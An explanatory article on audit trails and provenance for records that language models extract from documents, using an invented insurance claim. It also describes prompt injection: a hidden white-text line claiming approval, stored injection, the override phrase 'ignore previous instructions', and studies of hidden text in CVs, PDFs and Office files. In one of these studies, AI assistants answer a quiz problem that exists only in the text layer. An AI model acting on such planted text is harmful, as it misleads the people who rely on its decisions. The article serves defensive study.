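# Provenance and audit design for records that AI extracts from documents

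## What it means to extract records from documents with AI

Record extraction turns documents written for people, such as invoices, medical reports, CVs and emails, into database records that software can search, add up and act on. Clerks long did this by retyping. Later, programs processed standard forms using a template for each layout ("the total is the number in the bottom right box"), but they failed when a supplier moved the box. Since late 2022, many organisations have turned to language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text they receive. When that text is a document followed by a question about it, the continuation can be an answer. A language model can often find the total on an invoice whose layout no programmer has seen.

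EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though mostly in trials. Back-office tools, including those that extract data from invoices, audio recordings and medical reports, made up 64% of the reported uses. Insurers named inaccurate output more often than any other risk.

### Claim 1042

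Claim 1042 is an invented example, small enough to follow through every stage. It reaches a health insurer as an email with two attachments. One is a two-page PDF invoice from a clinic, with a treatment date of "03/04/2026", a total of "1.234,50 EUR" and the bank account for payment. The other is a psychiatric report on the patient. The originals are the email and its attachments, byte for byte as they arrived.

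Page 2 of the invoice also has a line of text stating, to any AI that reads the page, that the claim is approved. The text is white on a white background, so a person can't see it.

### From document to record

The first program to touch the invoice is a parser, which takes a file apart and returns its contents in a form that other programs can use. Many PDFs store text as characters, and the parser reads them out, including white ones. A scan or a photograph stores only pixels, so it needs optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text. *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines OCR as faithful transcription, in which the output should contain everything visible in the chosen part of the image and every element of the output must be checkable against that image. Under this definition, deciding that a certain string is the invoice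 total is a separate, later task. The output of the parser or the OCR program is the extracted text.

Newer systems blur that boundary. In a vision-language model, one network turns the page image into numerical vectors, a small connecting layer converts these into the form a language model takes as input, and the language model writes the output. It can write a transcript or go straight from the image to the finished fields, which leaves no extracted text to check afterwards. Li and colleagues warn that when the image is poor or the layout unfamiliar, such a model may fall back on what pages usually contain. Evaluators have reported invented text, invented table rows and missing passages. olmOCR 2's developers found that a bug had kept blank pages out of its training data, and that the model then produced text for blank pages. Fixing the bug left its benchmark scores unchanged, so the problem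 could not have been found from those scores.

Next, a model fills in a schema. A schema is a list of the fields that a record should have, and *ExtractBench* (2026), a test set for document extraction in companies, gives the usual recipe: each field has a name, a type and a description in ordinary words of what belongs in it. The benchmark's definition of the whole task fits on one line:

f: (document, schema) ↦ (structured data, evidence)

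The evidence is the page, and the box on that page, that supports each value. A field for which the document has no answer must come back as null, the database's word for "nothing here". One schema covers all documents of a type, however much they differ, and the benchmark's own example of such variety is insurance claims from different providers. A simple schema for claim 1042 might have four fields:

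| Field | Type | Verbatim value | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| treatment_date | date | 03/04/2026 | 2026-04-03 |
| total | amount and currency | 1.234,50 EUR | 1234.50, EUR |
| account | bank account number | as on the invoice | the same, without spaces |
| notes | free text | anything else that bears on the claim | unchanged |

The model usually returns its answer as JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values. Model suppliers can enforce the form of that answer. OpenAI's documentation for *Structured Outputs* says that responses will always follow the customer's schema, with no required field missing and no value from outside a fixed list of choices. A record with the wrong total, such as 12345.00 EUR, still satisfies the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) describes the gap between valid JSON and correct JSON as "real, large" and very uneven across models and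 kinds of source.

Ordinary code then converts the verbatim value, the content as it stands in the document, into the normalised value, the database's standard form. This step looks trivial, and it is where the date in claim 1042 can go wrong. "03/04/2026" means 3 April in most of Europe and 4 March in the United States. The clinic means 3 April, but nothing in those ten characters settles it. (The comma in the total is a hint. The clinic's address is a better one.)

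Often the model normalises values in the same step as it extracts them. *Structured data generation and extraction*, a University of Maryland course page, demonstrates this with a single command that extracts disaster-declaration requests from a government briefing in PDF form. The schema for the date field specifies year, month and day, and includes a note that the current year is 2025, presumably because the briefing omits the year. The stored date then combines information from the briefing with the year the programmer supplied, and the record does not distinguish them. The page describes spot-checking such output as crucial.

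Finally, other programs use the record, and most of them never open the PDF. For claim 1042, these might be a payment system, a fraud check, a monthly report and, increasingly, another language model that answers questions about open claims or prepares decisions on them.

### A typical task: electricity invoices

In *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Gómez and Sánchez (2026) ran nearly this whole pipeline on 2,400 synthetic Spanish electricity bills, 400 from each of six layouts. Because nobody publishes real bills, the makers of the dataset modelled the layouts on those of real suppliers, including Iberdrola and Endesa, and filled them with simulated customers and charges. A converter turned each PDF into Markdown, a text format that marks headings and tables with punctuation. The prompt then gave the model its instructions, the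 text of the bill and a schema describing every field.

Those descriptions matter because the customer's name on the letter and the customer's name in the contract are separate fields, and they can differ on the same bill. The full set has 107 labels, partly because one date can appear as "12 de enero de 2021", "12/01/2021" or "12.01.2021". Depending on its layout, a bill contained between 51 and 75 of the labels.

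The researchers normalised the text and compared each returned value with the known answer. Precision is the share of returned values that are right, recall is the share of the values on the bill that the model found, and F1 combines them as 2PR/(P+R). With no example in the prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached an F1 of 78.39% and the smaller Mistral-small reached 82.92%. One worked example raised the scores to 90.10% and 94.91%. Three examples, all from layouts other than the ones under test, raised them to 97.61% and 96.11%. Asking for one field at a time took 83 calls per bill and did slightly worse than the three-example prompt. Gemini's F1 varied by only 0.58 points across 19 configurations of the settings that control the randomness of the output.

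The gain from examples is probably real, although the run without examples covered all six layouts and the best run covered only three. The best run left out the easiest layout but included the hardest, so easier layouts are unlikely to explain the improvement. Earlier results on the same dataset show why language models displaced older techniques. A conventional classifier had 91.86% precision on layouts from its training data but 67.20% on a new one, while Gemini had 95.24% on layouts unlike its examples.

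Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would very likely score higher. But a better model would not recover the text that the converter could not extract from margins, images or graphical elements. Gómez and Sánchez reasonably excluded the fields lost this way from the scoring, since the models were not at fault. The 97.61% therefore covers only extraction from text that survived conversion, and a working database would still be missing the lost fields.

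Mistral-small had a different weakness. Its recall was close to 100% in most runs, but it tended to fill in fields that the bill did not contain, where null was the right answer.

Even in the best run, Gemini's precision was 96.18%, so about one in 26 returned values was wrong, or roughly two on a bill of this size. A bare JSON record doesn't show which values are wrong.

### A wrong date and a planted sentence

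Suppose the insurer's code reads dates month first and stores the treatment date in claim 1042 as 2026-03-04. If the patient's cover began on 1 April, the payment system rejects a valid claim. The patient complains some months later, and a clerk opens the record. If the insurer has kept only the fields, the clerk sees a date in March but can't tell whether the clinic wrote the wrong date, the OCR program misread a digit, the model picked up another date on the page, or the code swapped day and month, because each error leaves the same kind of value in the database.

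With the original and the verbatim value, the clerk would have the answer in a minute. The same code will also have swapped the day and month in other day-first dates where the day is 12 or lower, while a date such as 23/04/2026 would have caused an error that somebody noticed. To find the affected claims, the clerk would need a record of which version of the code produced each value.

This has happened at scale with audio recordings instead of documents. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported that OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper sometimes added words that no speaker had said, including a nonexistent medication, "hyperactivated antibiotics". The company Nabla had built a tool on Whisper for medical consultations and estimated that it had transcribed seven million visits. Nobody could check its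 transcripts for errors against the recordings, because the tool erased the audio for what the company called "data safety reasons".

The white line on page 2 is a different problem, and it can do harm even if the extraction is accurate. The schema has a notes field for anything else that bears on the claim. The line mentions approval, so the model copies it into that field, and the hidden text is now ordinary visible text in the database. Three weeks later, a second model goes through the open claims and prepares payments. It receives the notes and its own task as one stretch of text, without the page the line came from, and has no reliable way to tell which parts to follow. It may therefore treat claim 1042 as approved. Text that makes a model depart from its task is called prompt injection. It is called stored prompt injection when it is kept in a database, file or memory and a model reads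 it later.

### Originals before AI

Before language models arrived, two fields had already worked out in detail how keeping the source helps with the problem of the wrong date. One is clinical trials, which follow the good clinical practice guideline of ICH, the council through which drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common rules. The guideline requires source records, meaning the original documents or data or certified copies of them, to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete. Changes must be traceable and must not obscure the original entry. A copy counts as certified only if a dated signature or a validated process has verified that it holds the same information as the original. An audit trail shows who made each entry and change, when and, where applicable, why. A clinical trial audit examines whether people recorded, analysed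 and reported the data accurately and according to the rules.

Under the guideline, investigators should also avoid unnecessary transcription steps between the source record and the system that collects the data. AI extraction adds such steps because parsing, field-filling and normalising each produce a new version of the content. An extracted record at 96% precision is very unlikely to qualify as a certified copy.

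Data engineers arrived at a similar rule for more practical reasons. In *Phase 6*, a design guide from the data platform vendor Databricks, engineers store raw data in a "bronze" layer exactly as it arrives and never update or delete it. They keep cleaned and business-ready data in further layers, which they can rebuild from bronze when they find a mistake in the cleaning. The guide also recommends tracking lineage, so that users can explain how data reached their current form. Provenance, a broader term, means which source a value came from and what programs and people did to it on the way. Auditing extracted records means using that history to check values against their sources.

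### The cost of keeping the source

The raw material for claim 1042 is not safe to keep, although both traditions assume it would be. The insurer may need one fact from the psychiatric report, such as that a doctor prescribed the treatment, but keeping the original exposes an entire account of someone's illness to any breach or careless query. Keeping the original invoice also keeps the white line, which a model will read again whenever someone reprocesses the invoice.

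Writers on AI scribes, the tools that draft medical notes from recorded consultations, face the same conflict. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* argues for securely preserving patients' own words, because deletion can erase the voices that a doctor's summary may play down. It sets this against legal duties to collect little data and store it briefly, the risk of a breach, and a clinic's legal exposure if its verbatim transcript contradicts its final note. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* cites work by Gerke and Simon showing that suppliers differ in how they retain audio, transcripts and notes.

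Deleting the originals would remove some of the insurer's privacy risk, but it would also make the date untraceable. It would do little about the white line, because once a model has copied that sentence into the notes field, deleting the PDF leaves the sentence there and removes the best evidence of where it came from.

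## Storing the original, the extracted text and the fields as separate layers

A clerk needs more than the PDF to explain the wrong date in claim 1042. The insurer can store the original PDF, the extracted text and the database fields as separate layers, and prevent any program from overwriting an earlier layer.

### Six layers

| Layer | Who writes it | What a change does | What it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
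| Original | Intake program | Nothing may change it | The email it arrived with |
| Extracted text | Parser or OCR program | A new parser version adds a second text | The original |
| Raw model output | Program that calls the model | A new run adds a second output | The extracted text or page image, the schema, the model version |
| Verbatim value | Code that reads the model output | A new run adds a value | The model output and the supporting passage |
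| Normalised value | Normalising code | A new rule adds a value | The verbatim value and the rule |
| Human correction | A named employee | A second correction adds another | The value it replaces |

The language model has no write access to any layer. It returns text, and ordinary code checks and stores it. The code should save the raw output before parsing it. Otherwise, a reply with broken JSON may be lost, and no one can check what went wrong.

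The extracted text needs a label with the parser and its version, because a bad parse can cause errors in every later step. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026) describes a case at the German central bank. The bank's dataset came with text from an earlier extraction, full of odd characters (often where the page had checkboxes) and irregular spacing. Models given this text produced repetitive output and unreliable JSON. The researchers converted the PDFs again, which they could do only because they still had them.

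Many systems also clean the extracted text, for example by removing page headers and rejoining hyphenated words. The cleaned text should be stored as a separate copy. *STONIC* (2026), a procedure for measuring the values that language models express, stores the raw text, a standardised text and the text the model received, with identifiers for the changes between them. Because cleaning shifts character positions, *Parallel LLM Reasoning for Bias-Resilient, Robust Conceptual Abstraction* (2026) requires every cleaned string to keep a valid reference to its place on the page. Without that reference, the evidence links from fields to passages break.

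For the treatment date in claim 1042, the layers might look like this after a clerk has corrected the error:

```json
{
  "original": {"id": "o2", "file": "invoice.pdf"},
  "text":     {"id": "t1", "from": "o2", "parser": "parser 4.2"},
  "output":   {"id": "m1", "from": "t1", "model": "model A", "schema": "claims 7"},
  "treatment_date": [
    {"id": "v1", "recorded": "2026-04-08", "from": "m1",
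     "status": "present", "verbatim": "03/04/2026",
     "normalised": "2026-03-04", "rule": "month-first 1",
     "supersedes": null},
    {"id": "v2", "recorded": "2026-09-02", "from": "m1",
     "status": "present", "verbatim": "03/04/2026",
     "normalised": "2026-04-03", "rule": "correction, clerk 17",
     "supersedes": "v1"}
  ]
}
```

The verbatim and normalised values share a row here to save space, which does no harm as long as nobody edits the row.

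### Normalising a date and an amount

A date with a two-digit year, such as "02/04/03", has a third, year-first reading, 3 April 2002, according to *Use international date format (ISO)*, a tip sheet from the web standards body W3C. The four-digit year in claim 1042 rules that out, so only the order of day and month is in doubt. Swapping day and month turns 132 of the 365 days in a year into a different valid date. If treatments are spread evenly over the year, month-first code misdates about 36% of a day-first clinic's invoices without raising an error.

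Suppose the insurer finds the fault in September and has kept only the normalised values. It can't just swap day and month back, because another invoice may have read "4 March 2026" in words, and its stored date, also 2026-03-04, is right. If the insurer had also kept the verbatim value and the rule used for each date, it could tell the two cases apart and find the rows that the faulty code produced. It could then repair them with a database query and a rerun of ordinary code, without having a model read any invoice again.

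The amount has a similar problem. In German, a point separates thousands and a comma marks decimals, while English does the reverse. A strict English-language parser rejects "1.234,50" because a thousands separator can't follow the decimal mark. A lenient one that first deletes commas returns 1.2345, and the clinic receives 1.23 EUR, about a thousandth of what it is owed. A round amount such as "1.234 EUR" is more dangerous because it is a valid number under both conventions.

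Either a model or ordinary code could do the conversion. In *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) had five small models translate sentences containing dates, times and numbers between English and German, and gave points for both the value and its local format. When told only to translate into English, the best model scored 87.9% on numbers and 64.1% on dates. Specifying British English raised the date score to 74.9%. These models fit on one consumer graphics card, and larger ones would very likely do better. But Kaye's checker accepted both the British and the American reading of a date, so a swapped day and month would not have lost the point for the value, and an insurer testing its own system this way would miss the error in claim 1042.

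In Kaye's experiment, average accuracy across models fell from 50.3% to 26.9% when software extracted the dates and numbers from the translations and converted them. *PRIMETIME* (2025) tested six date-parsing libraries, and the best parsed 36% of the dates correctly. The libraries failed on unfamiliar separators such as "|", on ordinals such as "22nd" and on bare hours such as "1 PM". When a parser couldn't identify the year with confidence, it filled in the current year.

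The reason to normalise values with code is that the same version with the same settings makes the same mistake every time, so a reviewer can find all the affected rows. The results are no longer consistent if a setting comes from the clock, since a rerun in January would give a different year. The stored rule should therefore include the order of day and month, the number convention, any reference year and the reason for choosing them, such as the clinic's address. In a cautious design, the model returns the verbatim value and strict code converts a short list of known formats. If two readings remain, the code leaves the normalised value empty and a person decides.

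Some commercial products already return both the literal text and a normalised value. Google Cloud documents that its Document AI service does this, and that normalisation never changes the literal text. It also warns that the enriched data may change with new versions of the processor, so it makes sense to store the version. RubyDoc.info's *Google::Cloud::DocumentAI::V1::Document::Entity* also lists a label showing whether a value came directly from the text or from inference. That label would have helped with the University of Maryland's disaster requests, where the programmer supplied the year.

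### Why a value is missing

A database null can hide several different situations. SQL, the standard query language, leaves nulls out of an average without warning, so a monthly report on claim totals looks complete whether ten invoices had no total or the extraction failed on ten thousand. Each cause also calls for a different response:

| Status | Example | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| absent | The invoice gives no bank account | Ask the clinic |
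| illegible | A stamp covers the total on a scan | Check the original or request a new scan |
| not applicable | Discharge date for a patient who never stayed overnight | None |
| not yet extracted | The insurer added the field to the schema last week | Run the extraction |
| failed | The model's answers repeatedly broke the rules | Read the error log |
| not normalised | "1.234 EUR", convention unknown | A person decides |

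HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes a list of codes for why a value is missing. It includes "not-applicable", "temp-unknown" for a value that may still arrive, and "as-text" for content recorded as text, usually because it couldn't be put in the required format. It also includes "masked", for information withheld for privacy, with a warning that using the code can itself breach confidentiality. In claim 1042, marking the psychiatric report "masked" would reveal that sensitive information had been withheld.

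Yes/no fields need the same care. The prompt in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) covers 17 such fields in hospital discharge summaries and allows a third answer, "not_documented". The model may answer "no" only on explicit negative evidence, such as "patient denies alcohol use". If it also answered "no" when a note didn't address the question, the database would contain negative findings that no doctor had made.

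It is just as easy to confuse a failed extraction with a value that the document doesn't give. *Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (2026) describes a system that asked a model 53 questions about each abstract of a sarcoma case report. If an answer was invalid, code returned it to the model with the error message, for up to three attempts. If none passed, the system left the field out of the record and logged the last error. If the abstract didn't mention a number, the system stored it as "unknown". *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) describes a system that turns documents into a graph of facts. When extraction yields nothing usable, the program raises an error and never writes a placeholder, because nobody could later tell a placeholder from a real result.

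Benchmarks differ on whether to treat a field missing from the output as null. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* scores the two the same way. Contextual AI's benchmark, also called *ExtractBench*, separates them to distinguish omitted values from fabricated ones. Either approach works for scoring, but a database should keep the two separate, since a missing field may mean that no program has tried to extract it.

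### Corrections and new versions

A correction in this design adds a row and leaves the old one alone. To find out what the record contained on 14 April, when the payment system rejected the claim, the clerk asks for the last version recorded by then:

```sql
SELECT normalised FROM field_version
WHERE claim = 1042 AND field = 'treatment_date'
  AND recorded <= '2026-04-14'
ORDER BY recorded DESC LIMIT 1;
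```

The answer is 2026-03-04. With today's date in the query, it is 2026-04-03.

Database researchers call the period during which a value was in the database its transaction time. In *Language-Integrated Query for Temporal Data* (2022), each row has a start and an end time, and an update closes the old row by setting its end time, then adds a new row. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) applies the same method to chatbots' memories, and its delete command closes a row rather than erasing it. Closing a row requires writing to it. If the new row instead holds a "supersedes" pointer to the old one, the insurer can withdraw every program's right to change old rows.

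Valid time is the period during which a value was true in the world. Suppose the clinic changes banks on 1 May and tells the insurer on 20 May. A payment on 10 May matches the database but goes to the wrong account, and an auditor needs both dates to see why. *TGMS* (Zhang, 2026), a database for AI agents, has a separate command for each situation. "Retract" ends a fact's valid time because the world changed, as with the old bank account. "Correct" ends the transaction time of a wrong version and stores a replacement, as with the treatment date, while keeping the error on record.

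Zhang tested this by inserting corrections into a network of messages and asking 13 questions, three times each, about the network's state before or after the corrections. TGMS answered 89.7% correctly, and two systems that held only the latest state answered none correctly. Zhang acknowledges that those two systems could not have answered the questions about the earlier state, because they no longer had that information.

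A newer model's output always goes into its own layer, but whether it replaces the current value can be decided field by field, as Bayer did when it extracted data from old toxicology reports (*From archive to resource*, 2026). For species and diet, Bayer kept the existing human-curated value because curators had entered it from controlled lists or in structured form. For strain and route of administration, it used the extracted value if there was one. Where the old database had no such field, Bayer accepted the extracted value unconditionally, which is the weak point of the approach because there is nothing to compare that value with.

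When two facts can't both hold, Rajah uses the one from the later document. That rule suits a series of annual reports, but it would be unsafe for bank account details, because anyone who could email the insurer could redirect the clinic's money. For claim 1042, a clerk's correction should stand until another person reviews it, and a change of account should take effect only after the clinic confirms it.

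### Two designs from 2026

*Executable Schema Contracts* (Jonnalagedda, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company Intuit that answers questions from a mix of tables, JSON files and text. Code first lists every field that occurs in the data and gives each one an identifier. A model then proposes a schema, and a validator flags the schema for repair if it refers to a field that isn't on the list. The finished schema is a versioned file that controls how the data enter a graph database, which stores things as nodes and relationships as edges. Each raw record becomes a node that preserves its original field values, and everything extracted from the record gets a "DERIVED_FROM" edge back to that node.

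The insurer should also link each extracted entity to its source record during ingestion, while the program still has the record at hand. Searching for the source later would involve guesswork. In all four test datasets, every extracted entity had an edge to its source, but this doesn't show that the extracted information was correct. In one dataset of financial tables and text, four of the five uses of one relationship attached a year to the wrong kind of thing, such as a product category instead of a financial figure.

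Two other features would cause trouble for an insurer. Each edge starts from a whole entity, so if the email and the invoice gave different totals, the merged claim would have two edges but only one total, and nothing would show which document that total came from. The program also overwrites an existing entity's old values with new ones. To avoid both problems, claim 1042 needs an edge for every value and a new row for every change.

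*Conflicted Records* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) attaches records to stretches of model-written text in which some phrases should be removed and others kept. One model generates arguments for removing or rewording phrases, a model from a different supplier generates arguments for preserving them, and three other models vote. Each argument is a record containing an identifier such as C001 or D001, the stretch of text it concerns, one of five types, a confidence score and, optionally, references to source passages.

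Two checks on the verdict need no model. In the first, every upheld argument must have a matching instruction to remove, reword or preserve. The second takes the sets of text stretches that the two sides successfully argued over, A and B, and computes their overlap:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If J is above 0.85, an editor following the verdict would have to delete and keep nearly the same text, so the system quarantines the verdict. It does not repair the verdict automatically, because that would bring a model's judgement back into the check. Every verdict that failed the second check had passed the first. Among 36 items about disability stereotypes, 44.4% failed after a single round of argument and 16.7% after several rounds.

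The formula can still miss a contradiction. If each side upholds four stretches and the two sides share one, J is 1/7, and the conflicting instructions for that stretch go through. The history also has gaps, because the system updates each side's main document in place from round to round. The models themselves decide whether an argument is the same as before and keeps its identifier.

For claim 1042, code can assign the identifiers and run simpler nightly checks that every normalised value has a verbatim value and a rule, every verbatim value occurs in the extracted text, and no field has two current values. These checks catch broken links and some invented values. They would miss the swapped date, which has a verbatim value and a rule, and the white sentence in the notes field, which occurs in the extracted text.

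### The case for keeping only the fields

Storage cost is a weak reason to discard any of the layers. At one megabyte per claim, a million claims take up a terabyte, which costs tens of dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. In July 2026, LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* put the cost of extraction at between a cent or less and 27.8 cents a page. Extracting data from a million two-page invoices again would therefore cost about $20,000 at one cent a page and $556,000 at the top rate.

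An insurer that wants fewer copies can drop the layers it can rebuild. *STONIC* regenerates its request files byte for byte from the sources, and an insurer could do the same with extracted text and normalised values if it kept the exact parser and rules. The insurer can't regenerate a clerk's correction, or count on reproducing the same model output once a supplier has withdrawn the model.

Duplication also creates a risk that a program will read the wrong layer. A fraud check that reads version v1, for example, will still use the old date months after the clerk corrected it. The usual protection is a database view that shows only current values, with access to the older layers limited to auditors and repair jobs.

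The strongest argument against keeping every layer is legal exposure. The patient's lawyer can ask for the version history, which proves that the insurer rejected a valid claim because of its own software. The history also records the cause, a fault in date handling, and when the insurer corrected it. An insurer with only the fields would have neither the damaging evidence nor the explanation, and it couldn't find the other patients affected. For payments, the ability to explain errors and find those patients justifies the extra layers. A company that only counts how many CVs mention Spanish could reasonably keep the count and delete the rest. Where the law requires the insurer to erase a patient's data, that duty overrides the append-only rule, and the insurer has to delete the data from every layer that holds a copy.

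## When the text a program extracts differs from the page a person sees

Keeping every layer of claim 1042 preserves the line of white text on page 2 but doesn't flag it as a problem. The insurer has to compare the extracted text with the page as a person sees it to catch the line.

### Why one file gives two readings

A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions. One may set the font and colour, another may place a string of characters at certain coordinates, and another may draw a box on top. A renderer, such as a PDF viewer, carries out all the instructions to produce the picture a person sees. A parser collects the strings and usually ignores how they would look. The extracted text can therefore differ from the visible page even when both programs work as designed.

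Extracted text can differ from what a person sees in more ways when the source is an Office file. A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of linked parts. Footers and comments are stored apart from the body text, and a spreadsheet stores a number in one part and the rule for displaying it in another. A parser that skips a part loses text that a person can see.

| Cause | What a person sees | What a parser may return |
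|---|---|---|
| Colour | Blank paper | Text in the colour of the background |
| Size | Nothing, or a speck | Text too small to read |
| Position | The page up to its edges | Text beyond the edges as well |
| Layers | The object on top | Text underneath it |
| Number format | $1,000 | 1000000 |
| Headers and footers | A safety limit at the foot of the page | The body without the limit |
| Reading order | Boxes in a row, read left to right | The same boxes in another order |
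| Fonts | The intended letters | Other characters, or none |

Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found that two common PDF parsers returned every hidden passage in their tests, because these parsers extract the text layer without checking whether it is visible. A third parser, which has filters for hidden text, removed only some of the passages.

Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten widely used extractors on Office files by planting unique marker strings in places that can hold text and searching the output for them. In 19 kinds of place, at least one extractor returned text that a person would not see in the normal view, and in 12 others, at least one dropped text that a person would see. PowerPoint extractors mostly added hidden text, such as speaker notes, while Word extractors mostly dropped visible text.

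Most of these differences are innocent. In Li's sample of ordinary files, 7% of Word documents had hidden text and 56% had a footer, while 71% of presentations had speaker notes. In 7% of spreadsheets, a number format materially changed a displayed value. An insurer that rejected every file with hidden text would reject many legitimate ones, and it could still get a wrong amount from an honest clinic.

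### A sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five printed problems and an optional challenge, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. A second version looked the same on the page, but its text layer also contained a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0. Both assistants correctly solved the sixth problem (t is 3 or 8) when given the second version, and neither added a problem when given the first. Howard ran each combination only once, so the test shows that this can happen but not how often.

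Claude noted on its answer sheet that the sixth problem was in the text layer and not on the printed page. Codex noted on its own that it had treated embedded notes to AI as content, not as instructions. The text layer also contained some explicit commands, including a request to identify the model, and neither assistant visibly obeyed them. They probably accepted the sixth problem because it looked like the rest of the quiz.

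Security researchers distinguish two kinds of prompt injection. Instruction injection gives the model a command, such as "ignore previous instructions". Data injection plants false content without a command, so a model that does its task properly still extracts or decides the wrong thing. The sixth problem resembles both, since an exercise is part of a quiz's content and also a request for work. The white line in claim 1042 is data injection because it is a false statement with no command.

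### Hidden text in real CVs

In CVs, data injection is much more common than the other kind. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs for hidden text. The recruiting company hireEZ supplied the CVs with personal details removed, took part in the research and built both of the study's detectors into its own systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

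The main detector flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%. Data injection, mostly lists of skills, accounted for 90.5% of the flagged CVs in one dataset and 95.7% in the other. Only about 140 of the CVs contained a hidden command.

Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason that applies to any extraction system. Screening software often splits a CV into fields such as skills and education before it ranks anyone. "Hire me" fits none of those fields, so the software discards it, but it puts a hidden list of programming languages in the skills field, where the list looks like any other entry.

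The boundary between the two kinds is not sharp. The researchers classified one hidden sentence, "Approved to move to the next step", as an instruction because it imitates a finished task. They would presumably classify the white line in claim 1042 the same way, although neither sentence contains a command that a filter could look for.

Applicants were hiding keywords before language models read CVs. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share of CVs with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. That fits the estimated number of CVs with hidden text in the newer dataset, where applications grew, but their share of all CVs fell in both datasets. The study did not test whether hidden text helped anyone get an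 interview.

### Two ways to find hidden text

The main detector starts with four rules, which ordinary code applies to every piece of text in the PDF. It flags text if any of these is true:

- The font is smaller than 4 points.
- The colour is too close to the background. With red, green and blue each measured from 0 to 255, the distance is √(ΔR² + ΔG² + ΔB²), and the threshold is 15.
- The rendered patch of page is almost uniform, with a standard deviation in pixel brightness below 3.0.
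- Less than 1.5% of the pixels in the patch differ from the background.

White text on white paper has a colour distance of zero, so the line in claim 1042 fails the second rule. A CV with no flagged text passes. Otherwise, the detector sends only the flagged excerpts to a language model (GPT-5 in this study), which judges whether each one is an attempt at manipulation or an accident. The detector flags the CV if the model finds at least one attempt.

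The other detector renders the pages as images, extracts the text with a standard parser and gives both to a model that can read images. The model looks for extracted text that is not visible on the page and judges whether someone hid it on purpose. Because the detector doesn't rely on a list of hiding methods, it can catch a method that no rule covers.

On 62,029 CVs that both detectors could process, they agreed on 517 suspicious ones. The rule-based detector flagged another 276 and the image comparison another 85. The researchers then checked samples by hand:

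| Flagged by | Checked | Really manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 100 | 100 |
| Rules only | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 |

This gives an overall precision of 86.1% for the rules and 92.7% for the image comparison. The rules falsely flagged decorative text and watermark fragments. The image comparison's false alarms often came from the model labeling visible text as hidden. Checking a CV cost about 0.01 cents with the rules and 1.34 cents with the image comparison.

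Zhang and colleagues call the 1% a conservative lower bound, which is too confident. At 86.1% precision, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged CVs are false alarms. The detectors may also have missed many cases, because finding none in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. A 3% rate among the 61,151 CVs that neither detector flagged would mean about 1,800 missed cases, more than twice as many as the two detectors found together.

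Three general-purpose detectors, which look only at the extracted text, performed poorly on a set of 10,000 CVs with 100 manipulated ones. PromptGuard found five and PromptArmor seven. DataSentinel found 87, but only by flagging more than 90% of all the CVs. Both new detectors had already caught all 100 manipulated CVs, so this test can't measure how much better they are. The general-purpose detectors' poor results still make sense, because a hidden list of skills looks the same as a visible one in plain text.

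### CrackedPDFs and a perfect score

Nobody knows how many of the real CVs contain hidden text that both detectors missed. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) avoided that problem in *CrackedPDFs* by generating their own files. Their benchmark has 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 base documents, including invoices, memos and forms. A hidden instruction appears in 9,774 of the PDFs. The rest are clean originals or harmless variants matched to the injected files, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising traces of the generating software.

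The researchers tested the detectors on 2,919 files that they had kept out of training. F1 combines precision and recall, as before:

| Detector | What it examines | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Simple learned model | PDF structure | 0.502 |
| Hand-written rules | Fixed warning signs | 0.623 |
| Stronger learned model | PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Hybrid | Structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
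| Word-frequency model | Extracted text | 1.000 |

The word-frequency model's perfect score was an artefact. To check that each injection had worked, the makers had wrapped every hidden instruction in the same marker phrase, and the model gave heavy weight to words from that marker and from other synthetic phrases. The model would probably be of little use on an attacker's file, which has no such marker. The hybrid detector received text without the markers, and an audit found none among its features. An insurer that plants test sentences in old invoices could easily repeat the mistake by always using the same wording.

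The hybrid detector missed only two of 973 injected files, but it flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. A third of the test files carried an injection. If only 1% of an insurer's invoices carried one, the same error rates would produce about four false alarms for each real case. The detector also failed on one type of attack that the researchers had left out of its training, in which the message ran through the text as an acrostic. It ranked the injected file above its harmless twin only 42.4% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

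All the files are synthetic and one page long, with no scans and no attackers adapting to the detector. The tests cover only hidden instructions, so the results show little about data injection, which made up over 90% of the cases in the CV study.

### Rebuilding the visible document

Li also tested current AI products on Office files whose extracted text can differ from what a person sees. None of the five attacks contained an instruction. One put a pump's pressure limit of 80 psi in a footer that many extractors skip. Another used a slide that a person reads as "Contractor indemnifies Client" but some extractors return with the words in reverse order. In October 2026, Li ran each attack ten times on four chat assistants and four coding agents, which can write and run their own programs. The attacks misled the systems in 64% of the 400 trials.

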